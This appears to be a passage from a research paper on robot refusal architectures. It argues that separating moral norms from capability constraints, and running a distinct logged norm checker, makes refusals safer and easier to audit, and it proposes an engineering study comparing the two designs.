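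Hanson and colleagues could reply that people should wear seat belts even though a seat belt is neither necessary nor sufficient for surviving a crash. Their recommendation can be read as practical advice, based on the claim that separating moral norms from physical limits makes good refusals easier to produce, safer, or easier to audit. The two designs for Pepper don't refute that claim.

The need to relax capability constraints is a good argument for separate representations. The designer has to switch off the capability constraints while leaving the norms on, and labels are enough for this only if each constraint is purely one or the other. DIARC let a robot walk backward only if it had rear sensors or believed that the area behind it was safe, a precondition that mixes equipment with safety. If a designer labels this precondition as a capability constraint and then relaxes it, this also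 removes the safety norm, and the robot will report no objection to backing up blindly towards a person. A separate language for norms would encourage the designer to split the precondition into a norm that the robot must not move into an area unless it has established that the area is safe, and a capability limit that it has no sensors facing backward.

A separate norm checker can inspect any plan it receives, including one that the robot is too weak to carry out, and engineers can replace the planner without rewriting the checker. If each component logs its verdicts, an inspector can also find every refusal in which the norm checker never ran. A log from a solver that returns a single core is harder to interpret. If the core contains only a weight limit, the inspector can't tell whether there was no moral objection or the solver stopped before finding one. Listing every core would fix this,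 but someone has to request the full list.

Researchers could measure these benefits by having engineers build both designs, give them orders like Alice's, and later change some of the norms. The researchers would count hours of work, missed reasons and unnoticed mistakes. Svegliato and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they had seven experts program the same driving rule in two ways. Such a comparison would matter to designers even if everyone in the cup experiment had preferred a robot that gave no reason.
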